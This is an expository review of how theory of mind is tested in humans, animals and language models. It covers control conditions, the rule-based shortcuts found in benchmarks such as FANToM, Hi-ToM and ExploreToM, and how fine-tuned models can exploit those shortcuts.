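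Other experiments with barriers and goggles have had mixed results, so Gardner and Thorn tried to remove the attention shift. They showed the digit after the picture, so that nothing on the screen drew attention to one side while people answered. The delay, usually about 50 milliseconds, was only 15 milliseconds for the 77 people in their first experiment. The avatar still caused extra mistakes, but only when people had to switch between answering for themselves and answering for the avatar. Gardner and Thorn now explain the delay by attention and the mistakes by the mental effort of switching. The lower-level account therefore now involves two processes instead of one, which makes it less simple, though there is separate evidence for each.

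Attention is now the better-supported explanation of the delay, but that is no reason to think the participants lacked a theory of mind. When Conway and colleagues asked them to answer for the avatar, the goggles affected their response times. The participants could therefore use what they knew about the goggles, though they didn't seem to do so unless asked.

### When the first rival is the wrong one

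Experiments also support Heyes's explanation of the button-pressing task. In that task, one person presses a right-hand button for green while a partner presses a left-hand button for red, and the first person is faster when green appears on the right. The effect usually disappears when people do their half of the task alone. But it returned when experimenters replaced the partner with a moving brush attached to a metal box, and it disappeared when a real partner sat out of reach.

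The ball task gave a different result. For their version, described in *Measuring Mentalizing Ability*, Nijhof, Brass and colleagues (2016) showed 28 adults films in which the toy character Buzz Lightyear sees a ball roll behind a screen. The screen later falls, and viewers press a key if the ball is there. In some films, the ball is behind the screen even though the viewer last saw it roll away. Viewers then responded more slowly if Buzz had also seen it roll away than if he had left earlier and would still expect to find it there. Nijhof and colleagues concluded that viewers had been tracking Buzz's belief.

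However, viewers also had to press a key when Buzz left, to show they were paying attention. He left about ten seconds into the film in the slow condition and five seconds in the fast one, so responses in the slow condition came sooner after that key press. Conway and colleagues cite a 2015 re-examination of the original Smurf experiment, which traced its effect to a similar attention check. If that is right, the effect did have a lower-level explanation, but not the one about memory that Heyes had proposed. Someone could then have refuted her memory hypothesis and wrongly concluded that the effect came from mentalizing.

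There is also a second rival explanation for success on the reaching task. In one version of the task, a person watches a puppet put a toy in the left box and move it to the right box, then turns away while the puppet takes the toy out of the scene. In the other version, the person turns away before the toy moves from left to right. A viewer who tracks the person's belief should expect the person to reach right in the first version and left in the second. A viewer who only looks at the last place the toy was will look right both times.

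In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues report that recent attempts to repeat this experiment with infants and adults succeeded overall with the first version and failed with the second. Two of these attempts found that viewers favoured the wrong box in the second version, as the last-place rule predicts. Heyes's distraction hypothesis doesn't predict this preference, because a viewer who missed everything after the head turned would still think the toy was on the left.

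### The logical problem

With animals, the dispute has been more about rules of behaviour than about attention. In *Chimpanzee minds*, Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk suggest that people find it natural to credit chimpanzees with a theory of mind because, in our everyday psychology, we treat certain behaviour as obvious evidence of one. With Derek Penn, they also pressed the "logical problem", an objection that applies even to careful experiments.

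Suppose a low-ranking chimpanzee watches a dominant rival face some food as a human hides it. A mind-reading chimpanzee would infer from the rival's orientation that the rival saw the food, and then predict that the rival will take it. A behaviour-reading chimpanzee could predict this from the orientation alone. Nobody can observe seeing directly, so a mind-reader must infer it from observable cues, and a behaviour-reader could use any of those cues to make the same prediction.

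*Animal mindreading* (Heyes, 2014) traces this difficulty through the history of the field. In a 1990 experiment, one trainer watched someone hide food under one of four cups while a second trainer was out of the room. Both then pointed at a cup. Two chimpanzees learned to follow the trainer who had been present, but they could have been using a rule about who stayed in the room. The experimenters therefore kept both trainers in the room and put a bag over one trainer's head. Over 30 trials, the chimpanzees preferred the trainer without the bag, which at first looked like evidence that they understood seeing. However, they chose at random in the first five trials, so they had probably learned during the test to avoid the trainer with the bag.

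Later experiments dropped the training and let chimpanzees compete for food. Low-ranking chimpanzees were more likely to hold back if a dominant rival had been visible when a human hid the food. Heyes points out that they may have learned, at any time in their lives, that a rival who is visible when food is hidden usually gets it. Dominant chimpanzees may also have behaved differently when they knew where the food was, and the low-ranking ones may have responded to that behavior.

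Some researchers think such objections have gone too far. In *Factive Theory of Mind*, Phillips and Norby describe an experiment in which rhesus macaques could steal a grape from a box with working bells or from one with silent bells. When the experimenter had his head down, 12 of 14 monkeys chose the silent box. When he was watching, 11 of 16 chose the noisy one. Phillips and Norby doubt that any set of behavioural tricks would produce such flexible use of what others know. The second result is weak evidence, since monkeys choosing at random would do at least that well about one time in ten. The first is more impressive, but a rule such as "be quiet near people who aren't looking" would explain it.

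### Goggles and barriers

Heyes proposed a way around the problem in 1998, building on an earlier dissertation. The subject tries on a red visor and a blue visor and discovers that it can see through only the red one. It then meets someone wearing one of them. The subject has never watched anyone behave in either visor, so it has no rule about how wearers act. If it treats someone in the red visor differently from someone in the blue one, it must be drawing on its own experience of wearing them.

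Infants seem to pass theory-of-mind tests. Atsushi Senju and colleagues gave some 18-month-olds an opaque blindfold and others a see-through one that looked the same. Both groups then watched a toy disappear while an adult wore a blindfold. Only the infants who had worn the opaque one looked at the toy's old location, as if expecting the adult to search there.

Kano and colleagues adapted the test for 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans. Each ape first spent about five minutes with a white cloth barrier. Some had an opaque barrier, and others had one that looked the same from a distance but was see-through from close up. The apes then watched a film in which a person in an ape costume hid an object in one of two boxes while a man looked on. The man hurried behind the barrier, and the costumed character moved the object to the other box and then took it away. When the man came back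 and reached between the boxes, the apes that had experienced the opaque barrier looked longer at the first box. The others showed no preference. In this version of the task, the object's last location is the wrong answer, so the last-place rule cannot explain the result.

This is not strong evidence, though. Only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box, and the first place they looked did not depend on which barrier they knew. The difference in looking times had a p-value of 0.033, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about one time in thirty if the barriers had no effect. By a standard rule of thumb, that p-value favours a real difference over none by at most about three to one.

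Sceptics answer that an ape might learn from its own experience that the barrier blocks the line between an eye and an object, and then apply a rule it already has, that agents search in the last place to which they had an unblocked line of sight. It could do this without any concept of seeing. Kano and colleagues quote the reply that an ape which learns this way has still learned a psychological fact about itself and applied it to someone else. They accept that further tests are needed to exclude the rule, and that the apes may have tracked something simpler than belief, such as where the man last encountered the object.

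Results from dogs make the line-of-sight rule a little less convincing as a simple explanation. In *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024) tested 92 pet dogs with two tunnels, one with a clear screen and one with an opaque screen. The dogs remembered which was which. In one experiment, 23 of 32 went first to the clear tunnel when they wanted to watch the experimenter. But they were no more likely to follow her gaze through the clear screen than through the opaque one, and they did not prefer to steal a treat that the opaque screen hid from her.

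Earlier studies had found that dogs respond to whether something blocks a person's line of gaze. The dogs therefore seem to have had both the rule and the fact about the screens, but they still failed. If the apes used only the rule, the dogs' failure needs an explanation. There may be one, because even chimpanzees don't pass every version of the test. Lonardo and colleagues describe experiments in which chimpanzees used their experience of see-through lids when stealing food from a person, but ignored their experience of see-through masks when following a person's gaze.

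### Human tests and the two criteria

Most tests for human adults have had nothing like this scrutiny. Quesque and Rossetti, as already mentioned, faulted many of the classic ones, including the test with photographs of eyes. Tsui, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations*, later coded 27 tests by the mentalizing and non-merging criteria, and many came out well. These tests meet both criteria in their coding:

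- the Hinting Task, in which people say what a speaker means by an indirect remark
- Strange Stories, which asks why characters say things that aren't literally true
- the Faux Pas Test, in which people spot a socially awkward remark
- several tests in which people interpret characters in films

The two papers disagree less than it seems, partly because Tsui and colleagues included many newer tests that require following a story. They also describe their coding as preliminary. A coder can see from reading a test that it asks about mental states, but can much less easily see whether people could answer some other way. The dot task appears to measure what people think an avatar sees, and serious doubts about that arose only after researchers replaced the avatar with an arrow. Someone might pass an item of the Hinting Task just by knowing that "it's cold in here" is a common way to ask someone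 to close a window. A "yes" for the mentalizing criterion is therefore best read as meaning that nobody has yet shown that people can pass the test without mentalizing.

The eyes test remains popular despite its poor reputation. It appears in 41 of the 90 studies that Tsui and colleagues reviewed. They included it because it is so widely used, but noted the view that it has more to do with recognizing emotions than with theory of mind.

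If two tests measure the same ability, people who do well on one should tend to do well on the other. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (Gernsbacher and Yergeau, 2019) reports that the average correlation between Strange Stories and the eyes test across 27 samples is only 0.089, with a 99.9% confidence interval from −0.001 to 0.178. At that correlation, scores on one test account for less than 1% of the variation in scores on the other.

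Noisy tests correlate weakly even when they measure the same thing, but noise can't explain a figure this low. Tsui and colleagues cite a reliability of 0.73 for the eyes test, and they report 0.63 for a revised version of Strange Stories, from a single study. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities:

0.089 / √(0.73 × 0.63) ≈ 0.13

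So even perfectly reliable versions of the two tests would hardly be correlated. By itself, this doesn't count against the coding, because a weak correlation is unsurprising if the eyes test measures emotion recognition and Strange Stories measures mentalizing.

Strange Stories also failed to correlate significantly with the Faux Pas Test, which is a bigger problem for the coding because both tests supposedly meet the two criteria. One of the studies Gernsbacher and Yergeau cite for this had 123 participants, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.2 or more, but it could easily miss a smaller one. They list these studies as examples in an argument against the tests, so they may have left out studies that found a relationship. Still, it is hard to believe that both tests mainly measure one general ability.

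Some theory-of-mind tests may measure language ability instead of mentalizing. Gernsbacher and Yergeau cite studies in which vocabulary accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in Strange Stories scores, and vocabulary and grammar together accounted for nearly half of the variation in eyes test scores. People need to understand a story before they can reason about anyone in it, so these results don't show that language replaces mentalizing. But a high Strange Stories score may reflect reading ability, which is language models' greatest strength, more than an understanding of other minds.

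### What carries over to language models

Of the methods used with people and animals, controls are the easiest to apply to language models. A researcher can keep the structure of a story and replace the character with something that has no mind, much as Santiesteban and colleagues replaced the avatar with an arrow. If the model's answers don't change, a process that doesn't attribute mental states is enough to produce them. As with the arrow, this result would not prove that the model uses the same process when the story is about a person.

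Before their main test, Lonardo and colleagues checked whether the dogs remembered which screen was clear, because a dog that had forgotten would have failed for a reason unrelated to minds. It also makes sense to do this kind of check with models. If a model gets a story about an unusual window wrong, researchers should first find out whether it understood that people can see through the window.

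Models have one advantage over chimpanzees as subjects. The chimpanzees in the 1990 experiment could learn a new rule about bags over 30 trials, but a model with fixed weights learns nothing from one question to the next if each is asked in a separate conversation, so researchers can treat every trial as the first.

Heyes's explanations mostly don't apply to language models. A model reading text has no reflex to look where a face is pointing, and it can't be distracted by someone turning their head. Researchers have to find the lower-level processes that models do have, and then work out where each one would give a different answer from mentalizing. The experiments on people show why researchers shouldn't stop at the first plausible candidate. A control that excludes word association doesn't rule out recall, just as evidence against Heyes's memory hypothesis wouldn't have ruled out an effect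 of the key press.

The goggles test is harder to reproduce with a language model. An ape learns what a barrier does by looking through it, and must then apply that experience to someone else. A model can only read a description of the barrier, and telling it that nobody can see through the barrier gives it most of the answer.

It is also much harder to be sure that a test is new to a language model. Kano and colleagues made their barrier themselves, so they could be sure that no ape had seen anyone use it. Nobody can be as sure about a model's training data, which may include the goggles test as well as the Sally-Anne story.

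## Checking test items for answers that need no mental states

Researchers can check a written test for shortcuts before any model takes it. A shortcut might be a few lines of code that pick the right answers while ignoring what the characters believe. The check is especially worthwhile for language models because a developer can train one on thousands of similar questions, enough for it to learn regularities that a child who takes the test once would never notice.

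### Conversations that some characters miss

Kim and colleagues designed FANToM in 2023 to meet both of Quesque and Rossetti's criteria. It has about 10,000 questions on 256 conversations written by a language model. In one conversation, Kailey goes to get coffee, and the others talk about Linda's golden retriever while she is away. One question is what breed Kailey would think the dog is. The right answer is that she doesn't know, and the wrong one is that she believes it is a golden retriever.

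In FANToM, the wrong answers share more words with the conversation than the right ones do, so a model that matches words should choose badly. This design seems to work. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) reports that a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 got 27% of FANToM's two-way false-belief questions right, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

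However, a cue that reliably points to the wrong answer is as useful as one that points to the right answer, because anyone who noticed the pattern could choose the option that shares fewer words with the conversation. A model is unlikely to do this unless it has seen many of the questions with their answers, and Kim and colleagues say that FANToM is not meant for training. When Sarangi and Salam trained the model on it anyway, its score rose to 91.5%, even though they had mixed in true-belief and factual questions to discourage shortcuts. The model got no better at listing which characters knew a fact (43.0% before training and 40.9% after), although those questions were about the same kind of conversation.

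As a second protection, FANToM has several types of question about each piece of information, and a model gets credit for the set only if every answer is right. A shortcut that works for one type of question therefore isn't enough to do well. People got 87.5% of these sets right, and the best result for GPT-4 in 2023 was 26.6%. A smaller model that Kim and colleagues trained on FANToM matched people on individual types of question but got only 53.7% of the sets right.

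### Scoring a proposed rule

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, developed a general method for auditing theory-of-mind tests. They had trained a model on Hi-ToM, a test whose hardest questions ask what one character thinks another thinks a third thinks, and so on. They became suspicious when the model scored above 95% on the most deeply nested questions but only 89.5% on the simpler ones.

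The first part of their audit looks for rules:

1. Take a small sample of questions with their answers, balanced across types of question and answer.
2. Ask a language model to propose rules that might produce the answers, such as "choose the last container mentioned".
3. Write each rule as code and run it on other questions from the same test.
4. Compare its score with what guessing would achieve.

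In their notation, A(h) is the share of these held-out questions that rule h gets right. The baseline, A₀, is either the score from random guessing or the score from always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher. A rule counts as a shortcut if

A(h) − A₀ ≥ 0.2

and a binomial test gives p < 0.05.

Suppose a test has 100 held-out questions, each with four containers to choose from. Random guessing would get 25% right, but always answering "basket" would get 30% right, so the baseline is 0.30. The rule "choose the last container mentioned" gets 55 right. It beats the baseline by 0.25, and a procedure with a 30% success rate would do at least this well less than once in a million attempts, so the rule is a shortcut. With only ten held-out questions, a rule that got five right would also reach the 0.2 margin. But a procedure with a 30% success rate would do at least that well 15%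 of the time, so the rule would fail the second condition.

The margin makes the audit more lenient than the mentalizing criterion. A simple rule could answer 69% of a test's two-choice questions correctly without counting as a shortcut. The audit can also test only the rules that somebody proposes. Zhong and colleagues estimate that language models find about 80% of simple shortcuts, and accept that they may have missed some. When they call a dataset "shortcut-free", the safest reading is that they found no strong shortcut in it.

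### Scoring word cues

The second part of the audit measures how much a superficial feature, such as an option's length or the number of words it shares with the story, reveals about whether the option is right. Let Y be whether an option is right and Z be the feature. The score is their mutual information divided by the uncertainty in Y:

I(Z;Y) / H(Y) = 1 − H(Y|Z) / H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about whether an option is right, measured in bits, and H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty left once one knows the feature. A score of 0 means the feature is useless for predicting whether an option is right, and 1 means it predicts this perfectly. Zhong and colleagues average the scores of several features and flag a dataset if the average is at least 0.15.

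Suppose each of 100 questions has two options, and the right one shares more words with the story in 80 of them. Without looking at the words, one has 1 bit of uncertainty about each option. Knowing which option shares more words reduces this to

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.722 bits,

so word overlap scores about 0.278. The score would be the same if the right option shared *fewer* words in 80 of the questions, which means that this method can also detect a reversed cue like FANToM's.

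Averaging can hide a strong cue, though. If the longer option is right in 55 of the same 100 questions, length scores only 0.007. The average of the two features is then about 0.143, and the dataset passes, even though counting shared words gives the right answer 80% of the time. The first part of the audit would catch this, because 80% beats the baseline by 0.3, but only if the language model proposed the rule.

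### Shortcuts in four of eight datasets

Zhong and colleagues audited eight datasets and flagged four of them: ExploreToM, ToMi, FANToM and Hi-ToM. OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM passed. The shortcuts they describe in FANToM depend on particular words, while those in the other three depend on places or the order of events. These are the main ones:

| Dataset | Rule | Accuracy where it applies | Do the questions ask about mental states? |
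|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM | For "which room" questions, give the only room mentioned, or the most prominent one | 98% | Some do |
| ExploreToM | For container questions, give the last container mentioned | 72% | Some do |
| ToMi | For questions with "really" or "now", give the last container | 100% | No |
| ToMi | For questions about the beginning, give the first container | 98% | No |
| FANToM | For "Does this person know?", answer yes if the name appears in the excerpt | 85% | Yes |
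| FANToM | For factual questions, reject the option saying that the text "does not provide" the information | 100% | No |
| Hi-ToM | Give the object's location when the "outermost" character left | 95% | Most do |

The last column matters because the mentalizing criterion applies only to questions meant to test mentalizing. "Where is the apple really?" checks that the respondent followed the story, and finding the apple's last location is the proper way to answer it. The two ToMi rules therefore don't show that anyone can answer ToMi's belief questions without mentalizing. They are still a problem for anyone who reports a single score for the whole dataset, since Zhong and colleagues found that the two rules alone reach 75%.

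FANToM, which was designed to meet the mentalizing criterion, also failed the audit, with similar qualifications. Neither of its two rules answers the questions about what Kailey would think. The yes/no rule is more damaging because it answers questions about what a character knows. Someone whose name appears in an excerpt was probably there for at least part of it, so this is close to a crude access rule. The significance of the rule's 85% accuracy depends on how often the correct answer is "yes". The rule would also do much worse on FANToM's stricter measure. Each set averages nearly four yes/no questions of a given type, one for each character, and a rule that is right 85% of the time would get all four right only about half the time (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52) if its mistakes were independent.

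The result for ExploreToM is more surprising, because its designers built it to be difficult. In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that tracks where everything is and what each character believes, then searches for stories that a chosen model gets wrong. In the hardest group of stories, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 9% of the questions correctly. The two rules in the table together answer 87% of ExploreToM correctly, and a third rule, for questions about the beginning, raises this to 91%. These figures come from different samples of questions, but the search selected stories only by whether a particular model got them wrong, and did not test whether a simpler procedure would succeed.

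This is partly because about half of the questions from the search have the same answer whichever character they ask about. Sclar and colleagues call these questions "uninteresting" and treat them as tests of whether a model can keep track of events. In randomly generated stories, about nine in ten questions are uninteresting, so it takes deliberate effort to construct a story in which people's beliefs differ.

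### Who left first

The rules for ExploreToM in the table are world-state correlations, because they ignore the characters completely. The Hi-ToM rule is harder to classify.

*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses program-generated stories in which five characters enter a room together and then leave one at a time. Each character may move an object before leaving. A first-order question asks where one character thinks the object is, and a fourth-order question asks where one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks it is. The instructions state that characters witness everything that happens before they leave.

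For a first-order question, the rule gives the place where the object was when the character in question left. Given the instructions, this is the same as the access rule "people look where they last saw it". Most of these questions, like the Sally-Anne story, can't distinguish using that rule from reasoning about beliefs.

Taken literally, the rule gets a basic second-order question wrong. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are in a kitchen, with a pear in a bowl. Ana leaves, Ben moves the pear to a jar and leaves, and Cleo moves it to a drawer. Where does Ben think Ana thinks the pear is? The correct answer is the bowl, because Ben saw Ana leave while the pear was there. But the outermost character would normally be Ben, since the question is about his thoughts, and the pear was in the jar when he left, so the rule gives the jar. Its 95% must therefore depend on some other regularity in Hi-ToM's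 stories, unless the version that Zhong and colleagues ran was closer to the following one.

One rule that works is to give the object's location when the *first* of the named characters left. Ana left before Ben, so the answer is the bowl. It is still the bowl if the question is where Ana thinks Ben thinks the pear is, because Ana doesn't know about the move. The rule works at any depth because characters who leave early don't know what happened later, and those who leave late remember what the early leavers saw. It requires that the characters start together, don't come back, assume that nothing changes after they leave, and don't exchange news. In half of Hi-ToM's stories, some characters make claims to each other about where objects are, which can change the answer.

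A shortcut could explain why trained models find the deeper questions easier. He et al. choose the characters named in each question at random from the five in the story, so the first person to leave is among them in 20% of first-order questions, 40% of second-order, 60% of third-order and 80% of fourth-order ones. In a simple story where no character makes any claims, someone who always answered with the object's location when the first person left would be right at least that often. Sarangi and Salam trained a model on only the first three orders, and its scores on new questions also rose with order: 73.3%, 77.5%, 86.7% and, on fourth-order questions, 94.2%. Before training, it had done best on first-order questions.

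For first-order questions, whether these access rules are lower-level processes depends on the definition of theory of mind, as it did with Sally and Anne. Fourth-order questions are supposed to test whether a respondent can attribute thoughts about other people's thoughts. A respondent can look up who left first without doing this, so the rule is a lower-level process for these questions whatever the definition. Hi-ToM's nested questions therefore fail the mentalizing criterion to the extent that respondents can answer them with the rule, even if access rules count as mentalizing elsewhere.

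### Training on a test with shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues also studied what models learn from a flagged dataset. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on ExploreToM and then tested them on both ExploreToM and Hi-ToM. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the right answers, gave these results:

| Model | ExploreToM before | ExploreToM after | Hi-ToM before | Hi-ToM after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
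| 3 billion parameters | 49.5% | 96.4% | 38.5% | 32.5% |
| 7 billion parameters | 62.0% | 95.8% | 43.6% | 34.2% |

Two kinds of reinforcement learning, which reward a model for right answers it finds itself, gave much the same pattern. The larger model had no clear advantage after training, which makes sense if a simple rule was enough. Zhong and colleagues also had other language models rate one model's written reasoning, and its score for logical consistency fell from 4.5 out of 10 before training to 1.0 after.

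This is fairly good evidence that the models learned something narrow, but the drop on Hi-ToM is the weakest part of it. Hi-ToM has its own shortcuts, so a lower score there could mean only that the model had learned a rule that doesn't work on it. Training on a dataset that passed the audit can also make a model worse on another dataset. When Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned the larger model on OpenToM, its score on ToMATO fell from 67.5% to 56.8%, a bigger drop than either in the table. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning on the same data raised the ToMATO score to 70.4%, so the training method matters too.

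Sclar and colleagues found the opposite effect when they trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on nearly 80,000 ExploreToM questions. Its score rose from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM and from 68% to 95% on ToMi. ToMi scores improved most when every training story had at least one question whose answer depended on which character it was about. Sarangi and Salam used only 900 training questions and, like Zhong and colleagues, found that the Hi-ToM score fell, in their case from 44.4% to 37.1%. So a dataset's shortcuts don't determine what a model will learn from it. The studies differ in the model, the training method and the choice of questions, and nobody has isolated which difference is responsible for the conflicting results.

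Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained models on a mixture of Hi-ToM and ExploreToM questions, leaving out ExploreToM's yes/no questions because the answers were highly biased. A tiny model, with half a billion parameters, improved from 24% to 86% on fourth-order questions without having trained on any. A slightly larger model improved from 41% to 79% on Hi-ToM while its average response became 88% shorter. A short response doesn't prove that a model did no reasoning, since it can compute a lot without writing anything down. But it is hard to believe that such a small model learned to represent four layers of belief from a few thousand examples when looking up who left first would nearly always give the right answer.

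### Belief questions and intention questions

Based on their audit, Zhong and colleagues think questions about beliefs are prone to shortcuts because one can answer them by tracking the state of the story, while questions about intentions need reasoning beyond that. The questions in the four datasets they flagged are mostly about where things are and who knows what. The four that passed also include questions about goals, desires or attitudes.

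Eight datasets is a small sample, and they differ in much more than the kinds of question they ask. OpenToM and ToMATO both passed the audit even though they contain many questions about beliefs and locations, so asking about beliefs does not by itself create a strong shortcut. How the designers generated the stories probably matters at least as much.

An experiment by Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, allows a more direct test. They had a language model translate each story into a list of simple events, such as someone opening a cupboard. An ordinary program then worked through the list, rejected impossible events, and recorded the state of the story after each one. The language model answered the question using this record. If intention questions need something beyond tracking, one might expect the record to help much more with beliefs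 than with goals. For GPT-4o, it did the reverse:

| Questions | GPT-4o reasoning step by step | GPT-4o with the record |
|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA, beliefs | 85.3% | 91.0% |
| MMToM-QA, goals | 43.5% | 85.7% |
| MuMA-ToM, beliefs | 57.8% | 88.7% |
| MuMA-ToM, goals (first type) | 31.1% | 92.0% |
| MuMA-ToM, goals (second type) | 37.0% | 83.3% |

Scores on the belief questions had little room to improve in MMToM-QA but plenty in MuMA-ToM. GPT-4o evidently struggled with goals mostly because it had trouble keeping track of events.

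Goal questions still require more than tracking, because the record never states what anyone wants and GPT-4o had to infer it. Of the 40 wrong answers that Yi and colleagues examined, 27 came from bad reasoning about a correct record. In one, a woman opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them, and GPT-4o concluded that she was looking for chips.

The record does, however, contain most of what is needed to answer a belief question, because it includes what each character has seen and heard. So Zhong and colleagues are right that tracking helps more with beliefs than with goals. But "state tracking" covers both where things are and what each character saw. A belief question that can be answered by tracking what a character saw is a much better test of mentalizing than one that can be answered by tracking where things are, because applying an access rule may count as a simple form of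 mentalizing, while relying on a world-state correlation cannot.

Goal questions may also have shortcuts that are harder to find. The correct inference about the chips is that someone who sees a thing and leaves it probably doesn't want it. A programmer could turn this into a rule, "cross off everything the character saw and left behind", that answers some goal questions without attributing a goal to anyone. The rule needs a list of what the character saw, which is hard to extract from a story or video with a few lines of code, so the audit could easily miss this shortcut. Running the audit on the records from Yi and colleagues' program would be a fairer test of whether shortcuts can answer intention questions.

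### Shortcuts that models don't take

Finding a shortcut in a test doesn't show that a particular model used it. Lu and colleagues report that GPT-4o, without any extra training, got 69% on Hi-ToM and 46% on a separate set of fourth-order questions from the same generator. The rule that Zhong and colleagues found gets 95% on Hi-ToM overall and 99% on its third- and fourth-order questions, so GPT-4o would have scored much higher if it had been following that rule.

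A model may still follow a rule that often gives wrong answers. He et al. found that GPT-4 often answered a nested question as if it were a first-order question. Its second-, third- and fourth-order answers matched its first-order answer 72%, 65% and 60% of the time, while the correct answers match only 31%, 21% and 22% of the time. GPT-4 was apparently simplifying the question, which is a lower-level process. An audit that looks for high-scoring rules would miss this one because it produces so many mistakes.

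The case for shortcuts is stronger for models trained on these tests, since training rewards any rule that works. A rule about who left first would also produce the odd pattern of higher scores on harder questions. Researchers can check for such a rule by looking at the questions where it gives the wrong answer. Hi-ToM has 600 questions, so a rule with 95% accuracy fails on about 30 of them. A model that follows the rule should get nearly all of those wrong, while one that tracks beliefs should do about as well on them as on the rest. Either model could score 95% overall. Thirty questions is a small sample, but researchers can get a larger one by altering stories so that the rule and the character's belief lead to different answers.

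## Changing the story to see which explanation fails

The true-belief control for the Sally-Anne story changes one fact so that rival explanations lead to different answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) used similar controls with another classic test, the unexpected contents task. In its version, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without looking inside. When she calls a friend to describe the bag, she should say it is full of chocolate.

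Several simple rules also lead to this answer. The table shows what they predict after each of three changes Kosinski made to the story. The right answer to all three changed stories is "popcorn".

| Rule | Original story | Sam looks inside, then reads the label | The label says "popcorn" | A cousin tells Sam what is inside, and she believes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam believes the label | Chocolate | Chocolate | Popcorn | Chocolate |
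| Sam is wrong | Chocolate | Chocolate | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| Sam believes the last thing she saw, read or heard | Chocolate | Chocolate | Popcorn | Popcorn |
| Sam knows the contents if she looked or someone told her, and otherwise believes the label | Chocolate | Popcorn | Popcorn | Popcorn |

Correcting the label excludes only the rule that Sam is wrong. Having her look inside excludes the first three rules, so it is the most useful of these changes. None of the changes excludes the last rule, which is an access rule.

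### Forty tasks and their controls

Kosinski's test has 40 tasks, half about mislabelled containers and half about objects that someone moves while the main character is away. Each task has a false-belief story, three true-belief controls, and reversed versions of all four, in which the two objects or places swap roles. A model answers two questions about each story, one about the facts and one about what the character believes, and it solves the task only if all 16 answers are right. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, the result Hu and colleagues cite when they compare the model to six-year-olds.

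An older OpenAI model, GPT-3-davinci-003, solved 90% of the tasks in the first version of the study. It solved 60% after Kosinski revised the stories and 20% once he added the true-belief controls. The second drop is what one would expect of a model that assumes the character is wrong, but much of it could come from having more questions to get right. A false-belief story and its reversal have four questions together, and the controls bring the total to 16. A model that got each question right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, would answer all four correctly in 66% of tasks, but all 16 in only 19%.

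GPT-4's result is harder to explain away, since none of the first three rules in the table could solve even one container task. Kosinski argues that a model that remembered similar tasks would still need an ability like theory of mind to adapt its answers to the controls. That claim is too strong, because a model could adapt them just as well by following the last rule in the table.

### Ullman's eight changes

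Ullman (2023) replied to the first version of Kosinski's study, which did not yet have true-belief controls, in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He made four changes to the popcorn story and four to a story in which Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. None of the changes should confuse a reader who follows what the characters know. He then measured the probability davinci-003 assigned to each possible next word, using one prompt with "believes" or "thinks" and another about what the character loves eating or where the character will look.

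| Change | Wrong answer after "believes" or "thinks" | Wrong answer after the other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam to ignore the label | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is *on* the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
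| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

The model preferred the wrong answer on 15 of the 16 prompts. Ullman compares the model to a machine that answers 100 easy multiplications correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. He argues that crediting the machine with 99% success would be a mistake, because the failure suggests that it never learned to multiply. Kosinski answered that Ullman had used only two of his 40 tasks, and that finding a few tasks a model can't solve doesn't prove that it can't solve any.

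They are each right about a different claim. One clear failure refutes the claim that a model reliably works out what characters believe, but not the claim that it sometimes does. The direction of the mistakes also matters, because a merely confused model would have chosen the right word about half the time, whereas davinci-003 nearly always gave the answer that fits the rule "the character is wrong". However, Ullman did not report every change he tried, so the eight he reported can't be used to estimate how often the model would fail on changed stories in general.

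Ullman also wants researchers to start from a strong presumption that models lack theory of mind, because people readily see minds where there are none. That tendency is a good reason to distrust the impression a chatbot makes in conversation, but it matters less for a test with a fixed answer key, where nobody's impression affects the score.

### From seeing to knowing

Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested models on more stories with Ullman's kind of change. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) reports that in those tests GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right only 18.8% of the time when a mislabelled container was transparent. Yet GPT-4 had done well on Kosinski's control, which states that Sam looks inside the bag. The transparent version leaves readers to infer that she must have seen the contents.

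Pi and colleagues added the missing steps to each story one at a time. In one of their 14 stories, Anna is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam", and the model must say which of the two she loves eating. They collected 20 answers to each version of each story. Guessing would get 50% right.

| What the story adds | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
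| After reading the label, Anna looks at the container | 40% |
| She also recognizes what the label says | 27% |
| She also visualizes what is inside | 56% |
| She also recognizes what is inside | 90% |

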